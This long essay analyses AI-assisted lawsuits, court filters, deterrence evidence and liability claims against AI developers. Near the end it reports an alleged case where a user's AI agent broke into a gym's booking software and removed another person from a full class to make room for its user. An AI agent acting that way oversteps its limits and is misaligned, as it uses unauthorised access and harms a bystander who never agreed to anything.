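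Courts have often had to decide what to do about invented citations. *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal court's opinion, reports that Damien Charlotin's database listed 497 American cases involving lawyers as of August 7. The database's earlier total from April, about 800 American cases, also included cases involving people without lawyers.

The mildest response is to ignore the invented cases and decide the rest of the dispute. Sookman (2026) lists several Canadian rulings that did this. A strong claim can survive this if it does not depend on the invented law. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online, also has a rule against submitting non-existent cases or fabricated evidence.

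Courts can also make the lawyer pay and leave the client's claim alone. In an American case in Ropes & Gray's tracker of court orders on AI, the judge fined a claimant's lawyer and her firm $3,000 and found that they should also pay some of the other side's legal fees. Given these penalties, the judge thought it would be inappropriate to dismiss the case permanently. An equivalent is harder to find for people who represent themselves. Varholak said he had never sanctioned such a person for invented citations, since they lack lawyers' research tools.

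Some courts have gone further and restricted who may file. In November 2026 the Fourth District told a court clerk to reject future filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. He had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them AI-generated, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). In May it had barred another self-represented litigant, partly over invented citations. Restricting one person after dozens of bad filings saves the court time without burdening other claimants, but requiring a lawyer's signature from everyone would shut out the people whom lawyers turn away.

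Rules on disclosing AI use conflict even within one state. A standing order from the Orlando division of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida requires every filing to certify whether AI helped prepare it. Florida's state courts may not require this. Since June 2026, a rule change by the Florida Supreme Court has required anyone who signs a state court filing to vouch that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. The justices reasoned that this makes local rules on disclosing AI use unnecessary (Florida Supreme Court, 2026).

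The state's approach looks better for people with strong claims. An invented citation wastes everyone's time no matter who wrote it, and a judge or an opponent can check whether a case exists. A judge can't tell from a disclosure of AI use how strong a claim is, and the disclosure may bring suspicion on people honest enough to make it.

### A filter that removed sound suits

Unlike invented citations, weak claims are not easy to identify. A filter meant to stop them can let a weak claim through or block a strong one. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 provides the best evidence here of how a filter's errors can divide between the two kinds in practice.

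Congress believed that whenever a company's share price dropped, lawyers sued it for fraud in the hope of a quick settlement. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act therefore required shareholders to state in the complaint specific facts supporting a "strong inference" of fraudulent intent. It also stopped them from demanding the company's documents until a judge had ruled on whether to dismiss the case, so they had to find those facts without the documents.

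Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009), in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, studied 98 shareholder suits from the five years before the Act and 121 from the five years after. They matched each sued company with one in the same industry that had a similar fall in share price but was not sued. They used the later cases to build a statistical model of which companies get sued, then applied it to the earlier cases to estimate which suits lawyers would still have filed under the Act. They counted a suit as a nuisance suit if it failed or settled for no more than 0.5 percent of the company's market value, and as sound otherwise.

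| Type of case before the law | Share of companies sued | Predicted share under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 50% | 41% |
| Sound | 51% | 36% |
| Sound, no public evidence of fraud before the suit | 48% | 33% |
| Sound, with such evidence | 88% | 73% |

(About half of the companies had been sued because of the matching. Public evidence here means that the company had corrected its accounts, or that regulators were investigating it.)

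The fall in sound suits was statistically significant, but the fall in nuisance suits was small enough to be chance. Choi and colleagues conclude that the law discouraged suits that would once have earned a real settlement, with no good evidence that it discouraged the nuisance suits Congress was worried about.

The study does not prove that the law reduced sound suits more than weak ones. Falls of nine and 15 points are too close to tell apart in samples of this size. The effect on cases with public evidence is also uncertain, because that group had only eight companies. Settlement size is an imperfect measure of merit, since a company may pay a lot to end a dangerous but doubtful case. Choi and colleagues checked this by raising the settlement threshold to look only at companies that had paid at least 4 percent of their market value, and their matches. Where there was neither public evidence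 nor unusual share-selling by insiders, the share sued would have fallen from 57 to 24 percent. That comparison rests on only 23 companies, but it makes it unlikely that the suits that would have disappeared were mostly nuisance suits.

In an earlier study, *Do the Merits Matter More?*, Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007) reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that accounting problems predicted the outcome of suits after the law but not before it, and took this as a sign that the law had discouraged frivolous suits. But the same pattern would appear if lawyers had stopped bringing sound cases in which the evidence was still hidden. Two of the three researchers also worked on the later study, which was designed to distinguish these explanations.

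A similar rule could disadvantage people injured by AI products, because they can't describe a failed safety test that only the developer knows about. AI can help them write a more detailed complaint, but it can't supply those facts.

Whether a filter helps people with strong claims depends on its errors and on how bad the queue would be without it. The next table compares two filters for the court with 1,400 filings. One is fairly accurate and rejects 70 percent of weak claims and 10 percent of strong ones. The other uses the securities study's estimates and rejects 18 percent of weak claims and 29 percent of strong ones.

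| | Strong claims decided | Weak claims decided | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 900 | 0 | None |
| No filter | 643 | 357 | 4 years |
| Accurate filter | 810 | 150 | None |
| Filter like the securities law | 609 | 391 | 6 months |

The accurate filter wrongly turns away 90 people with strong claims, but more strong claims reach a decision than with no filter, and nobody waits. The other filter shortens the wait mostly by turning away people who deserved to be heard. Shareholder suits are a special kind of litigation, run by specialist lawyers, so the exact percentages may not apply to other claims. But anyone who proposes a filter for AI-assisted claims should have to show which of these two filters it resembles.

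### Letting defendants rule out a settlement

A different filter would target people who sue only to be paid off. Rosenberg and Shavell proposed giving every defendant the right to ask the court not to enforce any settlement of the case (*A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits*, 2004; journal version 2006). The defendant couldn't withdraw the request, so the claimant would have to win in court or give up.

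The person with a 2 percent chance of winning $8,000 would never spend $1,000 on a trial, but she might get a settlement of about $4,000 from a company with high defence costs. If the company can rule out a settlement, she knows she would end up dropping the case, so she doesn't file. The company would not use this option against someone prepared to go to trial, because it would lose its own chance to settle.

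The option doesn't require a judge to assess the claim, which is attractive if judges are short of time. But it filters claims by whether a trial is worth its cost, not by whether they are sound. Sichelman imagines a musician who has lost $45,000 because a website sold her songs without permission. She is almost certain to win, but a full lawsuit would cost each side $50,000. Today she can file for $350 and settle for about what she lost. With the option, the website rules out a settlement, she gives up, and the website keeps the money. Someone with a 0.5 percent chance of winning $1 billion would still spend $4 million on a trial, so the option would not stop him.

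If trials became cheaper, the option would block fewer claims, both strong and weak. If AI reduced the musician's costs to less than $45,000, she could afford to go to trial, and the website would have to settle or lose. But the person with the 2 percent chance would also go ahead once a trial cost her less than her expected award of $160. Since AI has so far cut the cost of complaints much more than the cost of trials, the option would currently do a lot of harm to people with small, sound claims.

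Shavell's later and more general paper, *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (2026), explains that settlement leads more people to sue by making suing more rewarding, but also makes being sued less expensive. The option removes settlement mainly for people who would not go to trial, so their claims lose their deterrent effect. This helps if those claims are baseless but does harm if they are like the musician's.

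Kozel and Rosenberg, in *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, suggest a filter that does look at the merits. Courts would not enforce a settlement until a judge had considered whether the claim or defence was strong enough for a trial. A musician with a clear case would pass this test and could then settle. But the reviews would take up judges' time, even in cases that the two sides would have settled on their own. Kozel and Rosenberg recommend the plan for class actions, where one review can cover thousands of people. With thousands of separate AI-assisted complaints, the reviews could create the queue that filters are meant to prevent.

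### Can courts use AI too?

If AI reduced the time a judge needs for each case, courts would need filters less. Suppose a judge spends ten hours on a case, four of them writing. If AI saved three of those four hours, a court that now decides 1,000 cases a year could decide about 1,430, enough to handle all 1,400 filings.

The saving would shrink if the judge had to check everything the AI wrote. Stanford HAI notes that judges using AI have also cited cases that don't exist. An error in a ruling is worse than one in a complaint, because no opponent can point it out before the ruling takes effect. AI drafting is safest where cases are nearly identical, like the flight-delay claims in Frankfurt.

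Sorting cases as they arrive could save more time, since weak claims do little harm if a court can deal with them quickly. Software could look for missed deadlines, missing facts or a claim in the wrong court, and a clerk or judge could check what it found. The software should not sort complaints by whether AI wrote them, because AI detectors' results depend so heavily on their settings that a court could move almost anyone's case to the back of the queue by changing those settings.

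Even good sorting software might mistake a strong claim for a weak one if the complaint is badly written. A court could reduce that risk by using the software to tell people what their complaint is missing and letting them add it, instead of rejecting the complaint. This would help most where a chatbot has added pages of case law and left out what happened. It would also help people make weak claims look stronger, so judges would still have to test whether the alleged facts were true.

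Arbitration could take some disputes away from judges. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which had handled the DoorDash couriers' claims, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. An arbitrator who only skims the draft may approve its mistakes, but checking it against the whole file saves little time.

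Invoice disputes between construction firms are a good place to start using arbitration, because the firms have a contract, written records and roughly equal resources. Injury claims against AI developers are less suitable. They often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth or on documents the developer has not handed over. A bystander has no contract with the developer and may not want to arbitrate, while a customer may have agreed to arbitration in terms of service that the developer wrote. Arbitrators' decisions also don't bind later courts, so they do little to settle what counts as reasonable care.

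Cheap arbitration would have mixed effects on deterrence. If an AI arbitrator had cut DoorDash's fee from $1,900 to $50 a claim, the couriers would have lost most of their leverage. But they could have had thousands of claims decided on the merits, and DoorDash would have paid mainly for the claims it lost.

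## Does more claiming make companies safer?

Even if the courts could handle many more claims, products would not necessarily become safer. A victim deciding whether to sue ignores the effect on future accidents and the lawsuit's costs to the defendant and the court. Shavell argued in 1982 and 1997 that people may therefore bring too many suits or too few.

### Too many suits and too few

The table gives one case of each kind. In both, the company is strictly liable, every victim who sues recovers full damages, and a lawsuit costs each side $1,000. Unless the company buys a safety measure, 1,000 accidents happen.

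| | Large losses, weak measure | Small losses, strong measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per victim | $5,000 | $900 |
| Cost of the safety measure | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Accidents it prevents | 100 | 950 |
| Do victims sue? | Yes, each gains $4,000 | No, each would lose $100 |
| Cost to society if nobody sues | $5 million | $900,000 |
| Cost to society if every victim sues | $6.6 million | $195,000 |

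(The last two rows add up the victims' losses, both sides' legal costs and the price of the measure if the company buys it. Awards cancel out, because the company loses what the victims gain.)

In the first case, the lawsuits make the product safer. Each accident would cost the company $6,000, so it pays $300,000 to prevent 100 of them. But the other 900 victims still sue, and the $1.8 million in legal costs is far more than the $500,000 of harm that the measure prevents. In the second case, the threat of lawsuits would have prevented almost all the accidents, but it isn't credible, because each victim would lose $100 by suing.

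Cheaper litigation lowers the total cost in both cases. If a lawsuit costs each side $100, the victims with small losses in the second case can afford to sue, and the total there is $105,000. The total in the first case falls to $4.98 million, slightly less than if nobody sued. If only the claimants' costs fall and the company still spends $1,000 on each defence, the total in the first case is $5.79 million, which is still more than if nobody sued.

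### How legal costs change the care a company takes

Litigation costs also change how much care is worth taking. In Shavell's earlier example, an accident causes a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10 percent chance of an accident, while high care costs 6 and leaves an 8 percent chance, so moderate care is best. If every accident also leads to a lawsuit that costs each side 30, an accident costs society 160, and high care becomes slightly better, with a total cost of 18.8 against 19. But the company pays only 130 per accident, because the victim bears her own legal costs, so it still prefers moderate care.

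Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld studied this problem in 1988. Courts could make the company bear the full cost by adding the claimant's legal fees to the award. But larger awards also attract more lawsuits, which cost money, so the best award may be higher or lower than the harm. If AI made lawsuits almost free, the problem would largely disappear, because an accident would again cost society about 100 and moderate care would be enough.

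Cheaper defence, however, removes part of the present deterrent. When a defence costs 30, moderate care saves the company money if at least 46 percent of victims sue. When a defence is free, that threshold rises to 60 percent. If half of the victims sue either way, a company that gets a free AI lawyer would stop taking care.

Negligence has a different weakness, which the legal scholar Keith Hylton analysed in 1990. If every company took reasonable care, victims would expect to lose and would not sue, so companies could then be careless without being held liable. Suppose that victims can't tell whether a company was careful until they sue, that courts never make mistakes, and that a victim who lost 100 has to spend 20 on a lawsuit. Suing is worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of accidents involve a careless company, so carelessness can persist in up to about 20 percent of accidents. If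 suing costs 2, that figure falls to 2 percent. Under negligence, cheaper lawsuits could therefore reduce carelessness a great deal, provided that lawsuits uncover it.

### Hospitals after damages caps

The theory allows for almost any result, so how much liability deters has to be measured. Much of the evidence comes from American medicine, where some states have limited what injured patients can recover. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied caps on noneconomic damages, which are payments for harms such as pain and suffering. They compared hospitals in five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in 26 states that did not.

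*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that preventable injuries to patients rose by about 16 percent after the malpractice caps, while payouts per physician fell by 31 percent. Zabinski and Black combined 22 measures of patient safety because each kind of injury is too rare to show a clear change by itself.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early draft for Jotwell, found the result surprising because few negligently injured patients sue, insurers pay most of the damages, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on her own record. She also pointed out that the measures come from billing records, which miss some injuries, and that something else might have changed in the five states. The increase was gradual and consisted mostly of injuries that didn't kill the patient, so studies of deaths in the first years after a cap could have missed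 it.

Most other studies have found no such effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps generally reduce the amount of care without making patients' outcomes worse. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, supported the research. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a study may find no effect because its data are too imprecise. Needleman, who favours raising California's cap, gives this point more weight. He argues that nearly all the estimates for tort reform in an earlier review of 37 studies pointed towards worse care, even though most were not statistically significant.

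Changing what the law requires may improve safety more than changing the size of awards. Some states switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by a national standard. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found that several measures of quality improved after the switch, while damages caps had no visible effect, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality*. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. Doctors who already met the national standard had no reason to change.

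### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

Active-duty members of the American military can't sue over malpractice by military doctors at a base hospital, but their relatives treated there can. Both groups can sue if they go to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the treatment of active-duty patients on and off base, using the relatives' treatment to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also examined what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

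*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) reports that military patients who couldn't sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care and 22 percent less diagnostic testing. The study, by Frakes and Gruber, covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 and found no evidence that patients who couldn't sue died or returned to hospital more often. On these measures, the extra care that liability encouraged seems to have brought little benefit. But Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Military patients are also healthier than most people, and their doctors are more likely to be salaried.

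This result is compatible with Zabinski and Black's. Frakes and Gruber compare patients who share a hospital, so their method is good at detecting decisions a doctor makes for one patient, such as ordering a scan. It would miss precautions that protect every patient there, such as better infection control. Zabinski and Black compare whole hospitals and count non-fatal injuries, which rates of death and readmission don't capture well. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore lead to both unnecessary tests and fewer mistakes.

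Like infection control in a hospital, most of an AI developer's precautions apply to everyone at once. The developer trains and tests one model for millions of users, so it can't easily take extra care only with those who seem likely to sue.

### Late flights into Europe

Flight compensation gives clearer evidence. The European rules apply to every flight that leaves the EU, but on flights into the EU they apply only to European airlines. If an Air France flight and a US airline's flight from New York to Paris both arrive four hours late, Air France may owe each of its passengers €600, while the US airline owes nothing under these rules.

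Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2018) used this difference to estimate the effect of the rules. Covered flights were 5 percent more likely to arrive on time, and their average delay was almost four minutes shorter. The effect was strongest on routes with little competition. This suggests that airlines already had more reason to be punctual where passengers could easily choose another airline.

The rules depend on people making claims. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski argue in *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality* (2018) that the regulation worked partly because it created business for claim agencies. This is the closest parallel to AI-assisted claiming, but the study measures the effect of the compensation rules as a whole, so it can't show how much of that effect came from the agencies.

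Both sides in the political dispute over these rules have used weaker evidence. IATA, the airlines' trade association, objects that European delays have increased. But crowded airports delay both covered and uncovered flights, so total delays can rise even if the rules prevent some. SkyRefund, which makes money from claims, publicises a 2025 report that found covered flights up to 70 percent less likely than American ones to be more than three hours late. Passenger-rights advocates commissioned the report, and weather and air traffic control also differ between the continents.

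Airlines may respond more reliably than doctors because passengers can claim fixed compensation without proving carelessness, which makes the penalty easier to predict. An AI developer would face a similar incentive if many customers could claim a known sum for the same fault. If each claimant needed experts to prove negligence, the developer's position would be closer to a doctor's, except that a large company may pay the damages itself.

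Evidence from other fields is mixed. New Zealand and Quebec largely replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault compensation, and some researchers found that road deaths then rose markedly. Engstrom reports that studies found no effect in American states that made less complete changes.

Rubin and Shepherd found that several limits on liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths, excluding car accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs reduce prices, so people can buy more medicine and safety equipment. But comparisons between states are a poor test of how liability affects product safety. A manufacturer that sells one design nationwide has little reason to change it when one state changes its law, and the same is true of a company that offers one AI model nationwide.

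### Do customers and regulators already demand safety?

Even if liability deters, it may add little where companies have other reasons to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell made this argument about widely sold products in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, and regulators set safety standards, so manufacturers may take care without the threat of a lawsuit. Many victims also have insurance that pays their medical bills. Polinsky and Shavell weighed these limited benefits against legal and administrative costs of roughly a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. The studies they could find, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, gave no clear sign that liability had made the products safer.

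A $3 million measure would have fixed the faulty AI agent in the first example. If news of the fault would cost the developer $5 million in sales, the developer would buy the measure even without liability, and liability would add only the legal costs of any remaining accidents. But if customers never connect their losses with the agent, the developer loses no sales, and liability may be its only financial reason to fix the fault.

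The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They doubted that customers know enough about most products to punish a careless manufacturer, or that regulators reliably make up for this. They also argued that three kinds of product, all closely regulated, are a weak basis for conclusions about the rest. And they thought a lawsuit has value apart from deterrence, because it lets an injured person hold whoever wronged her to account.

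In *Against the Law?*, Goldberg (2013) also criticises how economists study deterrence. Economists tend to treat damages as a fee for causing harm, while negligence law tells people not to be careless. Goldberg argues that a study of how people respond to a fee therefore doesn't test how they respond to a legal duty. If managers want to obey the law for its own sake, one clear ruling could change their behaviour more than the expected-liability formula predicts. The Frakes and Jena result fits this idea, though doctors who changed their practice may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits.

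Polinsky and Shavell's argument is strongest for harms that customers notice and can avoid. A coding tool that keeps deleting files will quickly lose users. The argument is much weaker for harms that are hard to trace and for harms to bystanders, who aren't customers and so can't stop buying the product. It also relies on regulation to make products safer, and few rules yet bind AI developers. Liability can therefore improve safety more for these harms than for those caused by a defective toaster, but the improvement may not be worth the legal costs.

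### How much of the money reaches victims?

*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market think tank R Street, puts the share of tort spending that goes to lawyers and administration much higher, at 70 to 80 cents of every dollar.

That is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Polinsky and Shavell's figure works out to 50 cents of every dollar, and Ball, who also opposes broad liability for AI developers, uses about the same share. In the malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues studied, litigation costs on both sides came to 54 percent of the compensation, including an assumed 35 percent for the claimants' lawyers. About 45 cents of every dollar spent therefore went to litigation, excluding the insurers' general overhead.

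The difference may come from what counts as compensation. In the early 2000s, the insurance consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin estimated that 22 cents of each tort dollar paid for victims' economic losses, 24 cents for pain and suffering, and 54 cents for lawyers and administration. If only economic losses count as compensation, 78 cents went elsewhere. Whether or not R Street's figure comes from such a calculation, about half is the better-supported estimate.

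Cheaper litigation might not reduce that share, even if it helps victims. Suppose 100 people with serious injuries each receive $50,000, and each case costs another $50,000 in legal and administrative expenses. AI then cuts those expenses to $40,000 a case and makes 1,000 small claims worth bringing. The small claims bring in an average of $2,000, counting those that fail, and cost $3,000 each to process. Victims now receive $7 million instead of $5 million, but expenses are also $7 million, so overhead is still half of the total.

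Overhead is a poor measure of whether the system is working. If suing were so expensive that nobody did it, there would be no overhead. The measure also leaves out accidents that never happened because a company feared a lawsuit.

### Cheaper responses than fixing the product

A company that expects more claims can make its product safer, but it can also look for ways to make the claims fail or stop offering whatever leads to them.

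A warning is often the cheapest option. The 1,000 victims of the faulty agent would win $4 million on average if they all sued, so the developer had reason to spend $3 million on the safety measure. Suppose a line of small print cost nothing and halved each victim's chance of winning. Expected awards would fall to $2 million, and the developer would print the warning and leave the fault in place. That might be a good result if customers read the warning and checked the agent's work, but if they ignored it, all 1,000 would still lose their money.

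Withdrawing a product prevents accidents, but customers also lose its benefits. ERA, a trade association for regional airlines, gives the example of Tus Airways, which paid passengers €950,000 in compensation in 2018, more than 5 percent of its turnover. The next year the airline dropped all the routes where long delays were likely. Withdrawal is a good response when a product does more harm than good. But a company considers its own profit rather than everything its customers gain, so it may also withdraw a product worth keeping.

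Companies can also adapt to the exact terms of the rule. IATA says the three-hour limit for flight compensation often leaves airlines too little time to bring in a replacement aircraft, so they sometimes cancel the flight and pay, although most passengers would rather arrive late. Skift's *Europe’s New Rules Leave Airlines With the Same €8 Billion Problem* reports that airlines wanted a longer limit, but the EU kept three hours when it revised the rules in 2026.

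A company can also respond to claims by refusing to serve risky customers or by rewriting its contracts, neither of which requires it to address the cause of the harm. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe surveys in which doctors report avoiding risky procedures for fear of a lawsuit, which can leave the sickest patients without treatment. DoorDash rewrote its contracts when thousands of couriers filed claims.

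The most damaging response may be to avoid creating evidence. Engstrom notes that many experts believe malpractice liability discourages doctors from admitting mistakes, which makes it harder for others to learn from them. A company's lawyers might likewise advise it not to run a safety test whose results a claimant could later obtain. Negligence law also rewards precautions that are easy to prove. A manager may choose a documented checklist over a design that would prevent more accidents but would be hard to explain to a jury.

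Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness. Strict liability would also reduce it, because a company that has to pay however careful it was gains less by hiding what it knew. The company could still gain by hiding evidence that its product caused the harm.

### One large claim or a thousand small ones

Companies can also learn from claims what is going wrong with a product, and make it safer. R Street doubts that lawsuits inform companies well, saying they provide "fragmentary, delayed signals". That is a fair criticism of a single lawsuit that takes years and ends in a confidential settlement, but cheap claims could arrive sooner and in greater numbers.

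A company can spot a change more easily when it receives many claims. If it normally receives 1,000 a year and the claims are independent, the total will typically vary by about 32 through chance alone. An increase to 1,100 is a strong sign that something has changed, perhaps because of an update. A company that averages one large claim a year learns very little from receiving two, because it would receive two or more by chance in about a quarter of years.

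American anaesthetists have used claims in this way. From the mid-1980s, their professional society collected closed malpractice files from insurers and looked for patterns that no single hospital had enough cases to see clearly. Breathing problems caused the most injuries, and better monitoring could have prevented many of them.

A company learns less from a thousand claims if they all come from a single incident or were copied from the same template. It also learns little from claims about a problem it already knows about. An airline knows when its flights are late, for example, so compensation claims discourage delays mainly by making them expensive. AI-written complaints may also lack the details that an engineer would need.

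A single large claim can be more useful when the cause is hard to find. With enough money at stake, both sides will pay experts to examine the product, and the claimant can demand internal documents that the company's own managers may never have read. A $500 claim is too small to justify that expense. A thousand small claims are most useful when they describe different incidents in enough detail to compare, and the lawyers who settle them pass that information on to the product's designers.

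## Which harms from AI would cheaper lawsuits reach?

Cheaper lawsuits help most when cost is the main obstacle to a claim. For harms from AI, this is probably true of losses from a few hundred to some tens of thousands of dollars. A loss of a few dollars isn't worth pursuing even if drafting is free, and people with very large losses can often find a lawyer already. Their main obstacle is more likely to be proof, unsettled law or a defendant that can't pay.

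| Obstacle | Small losses spread over many users | Death or serious injury | Harm to outsiders by AI agents | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cost | Too high for one person, affordable for a group | Lawyers often cover it | Too high if the loss is small | Small next to the harm |
| Proof of causation | Users may not notice the loss | Often the main dispute | The agent may be hard to trace | Depends on the event |
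| Company records | Needed to show what happened | Needed, though chat logs help | Needed to find the fault | Needed, if they survive |
| Contract terms | Often a major obstacle | May bind users, less clearly their relatives | Usually none | Usually none for bystanders |
| Legal duty | Depends on the statute | Unclear whether a chatbot is a product | Unclear for misuse and financial loss | Courts may limit enormous liability |
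| Ability to pay | Rarely a problem with large developers | Rarely a problem with large developers | A user or small firm may have little money | The main obstacle |

### Small losses spread over many users

Suppose an AI subscription service overcharges a million customers by $40 each. A customer with an even chance of winning would recover $20 on average, which doesn't cover a $50 filing fee, so she won't sue even if a chatbot drafts the complaint for free. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same claim, can still be worth bringing. The customers have lost $40 million in total, so with the same even chance of winning, a lawyer who took a quarter of the award would earn $5 million on average.

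Users have recently filed several proposed class actions against AI companies. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users accused OpenAI of letting outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children sued the company in October over its collection of children's data.

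Contract terms can block such suits. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for American consumers send most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. Users also give up the right to join a class action. The arbitrators may handle similar claims in batches of up to 50, which gives users less leverage than the DoorDash couriers had.

The same terms limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the past year, whichever is more. If the faulty AI agent's 1,000 victims had each paid $20 a month under such a contract, each $8,000 claim would be capped at $240, and nobody would sue even at the lower cost of $1,000. Courts don't always enforce these limits, but a claimant who has to challenge one must win that dispute before she can argue about the fault itself.

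A company that fails to get a case into arbitration can still win on other grounds. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. The users had accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to rely on its cloud computing.

Proof is a separate problem. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit in which users accused Google of tracking their private communications through its Gemini assistant, because they hadn't been specific enough about what data Google had accessed or what harm might follow. The judge let them try again, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, but the missing facts are on Google's computers.

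### Death and serious injury

Legal cost matters less when the possible award is large. A lawyer who spends $122,140 on a case, the median estimate for malpractice, and takes a third of the award needs an expected award of about $366,000 to break even. For a $5 million claim, a 7.3 percent chance of winning is enough. If AI cut the lawyer's costs by 35 percent, a 4.8 percent chance would be enough, so the saving would add only claims that are very likely to fail.

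Lawyers are already bringing these cases. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). A law firm and an advocacy organisation represented them. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against the company (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The request to combine them discussed eight cases, five of them over deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)).

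By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination makes suing cheaper even without AI, because one judge can handle questions the cases share. If all 33 suits used the same $500,000 of expert evidence, the cost would be about $15,000 per claimant.

The main disagreement in Raine's case is over causation. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). To resolve this, a court has to judge what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

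Chat logs give these families evidence that most accident victims lack. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, found that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. But the families need OpenAI's own records to show what it knew about the risk or which safeguards it rejected.

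Courts also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that the chatbot is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families say that design choices, such as encouraging emotional intimacy, made it defective. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still developing.

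A ruling on any of these questions would affect far more claims than making complaints cheaper to file would. If courts decide that chatbots are products, lawyers may find it worthwhile to represent claimants they now turn away. If courts decide they are not, many of those claimants will still have no case worth bringing, even if filing costs very little.

### What Europe's new rules change

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for defects and treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. OpenAI therefore could not escape product liability in the EU just by calling ChatGPT a service.

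Under the directive, the claimant still has to prove a defect, her damage and the link between them. But if she offers enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to disprove each presumption.

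Better access to proof can matter more than lower legal costs. Suppose a lawsuit costs each side $10,000 and the claimant has a 10 percent chance of winning. If each side pays its own costs, she needs more than $100,000 at stake to sue. Halving her costs lowers that threshold to $50,000, but if better proof raises her chance of winning to 50 percent, the threshold falls to $20,000. Under a loser-pays rule, which is common in Europe, the same increase in her chance of winning lowers the threshold from $180,000 to $20,000.

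The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the 1,000 people who each lost $8,000 to a faulty agent would need another legal basis for their claims. Information also doesn't count as a product under the directive, so a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice may argue that the harm came from the information, not the software.

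### Harm to people who never used the AI

Axios describes an Australian man who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and left the problem to his AI agent. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another person off the list to make room for him. The person who lost her place hadn't agreed to any terms of service, so no arbitration clause prevented her from suing. But her loss was too small to sue over, and she might never have learned what happened.

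She would also have to decide whom to sue. The user gave the instruction, but one company may have built the model, another adapted it and a third hosted it. Anat Lior, a law professor, thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She argues that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the software, as they could if a self-driving car ran a red light. That inference is harder to draw when an agent's actions look like an ordinary human hack.

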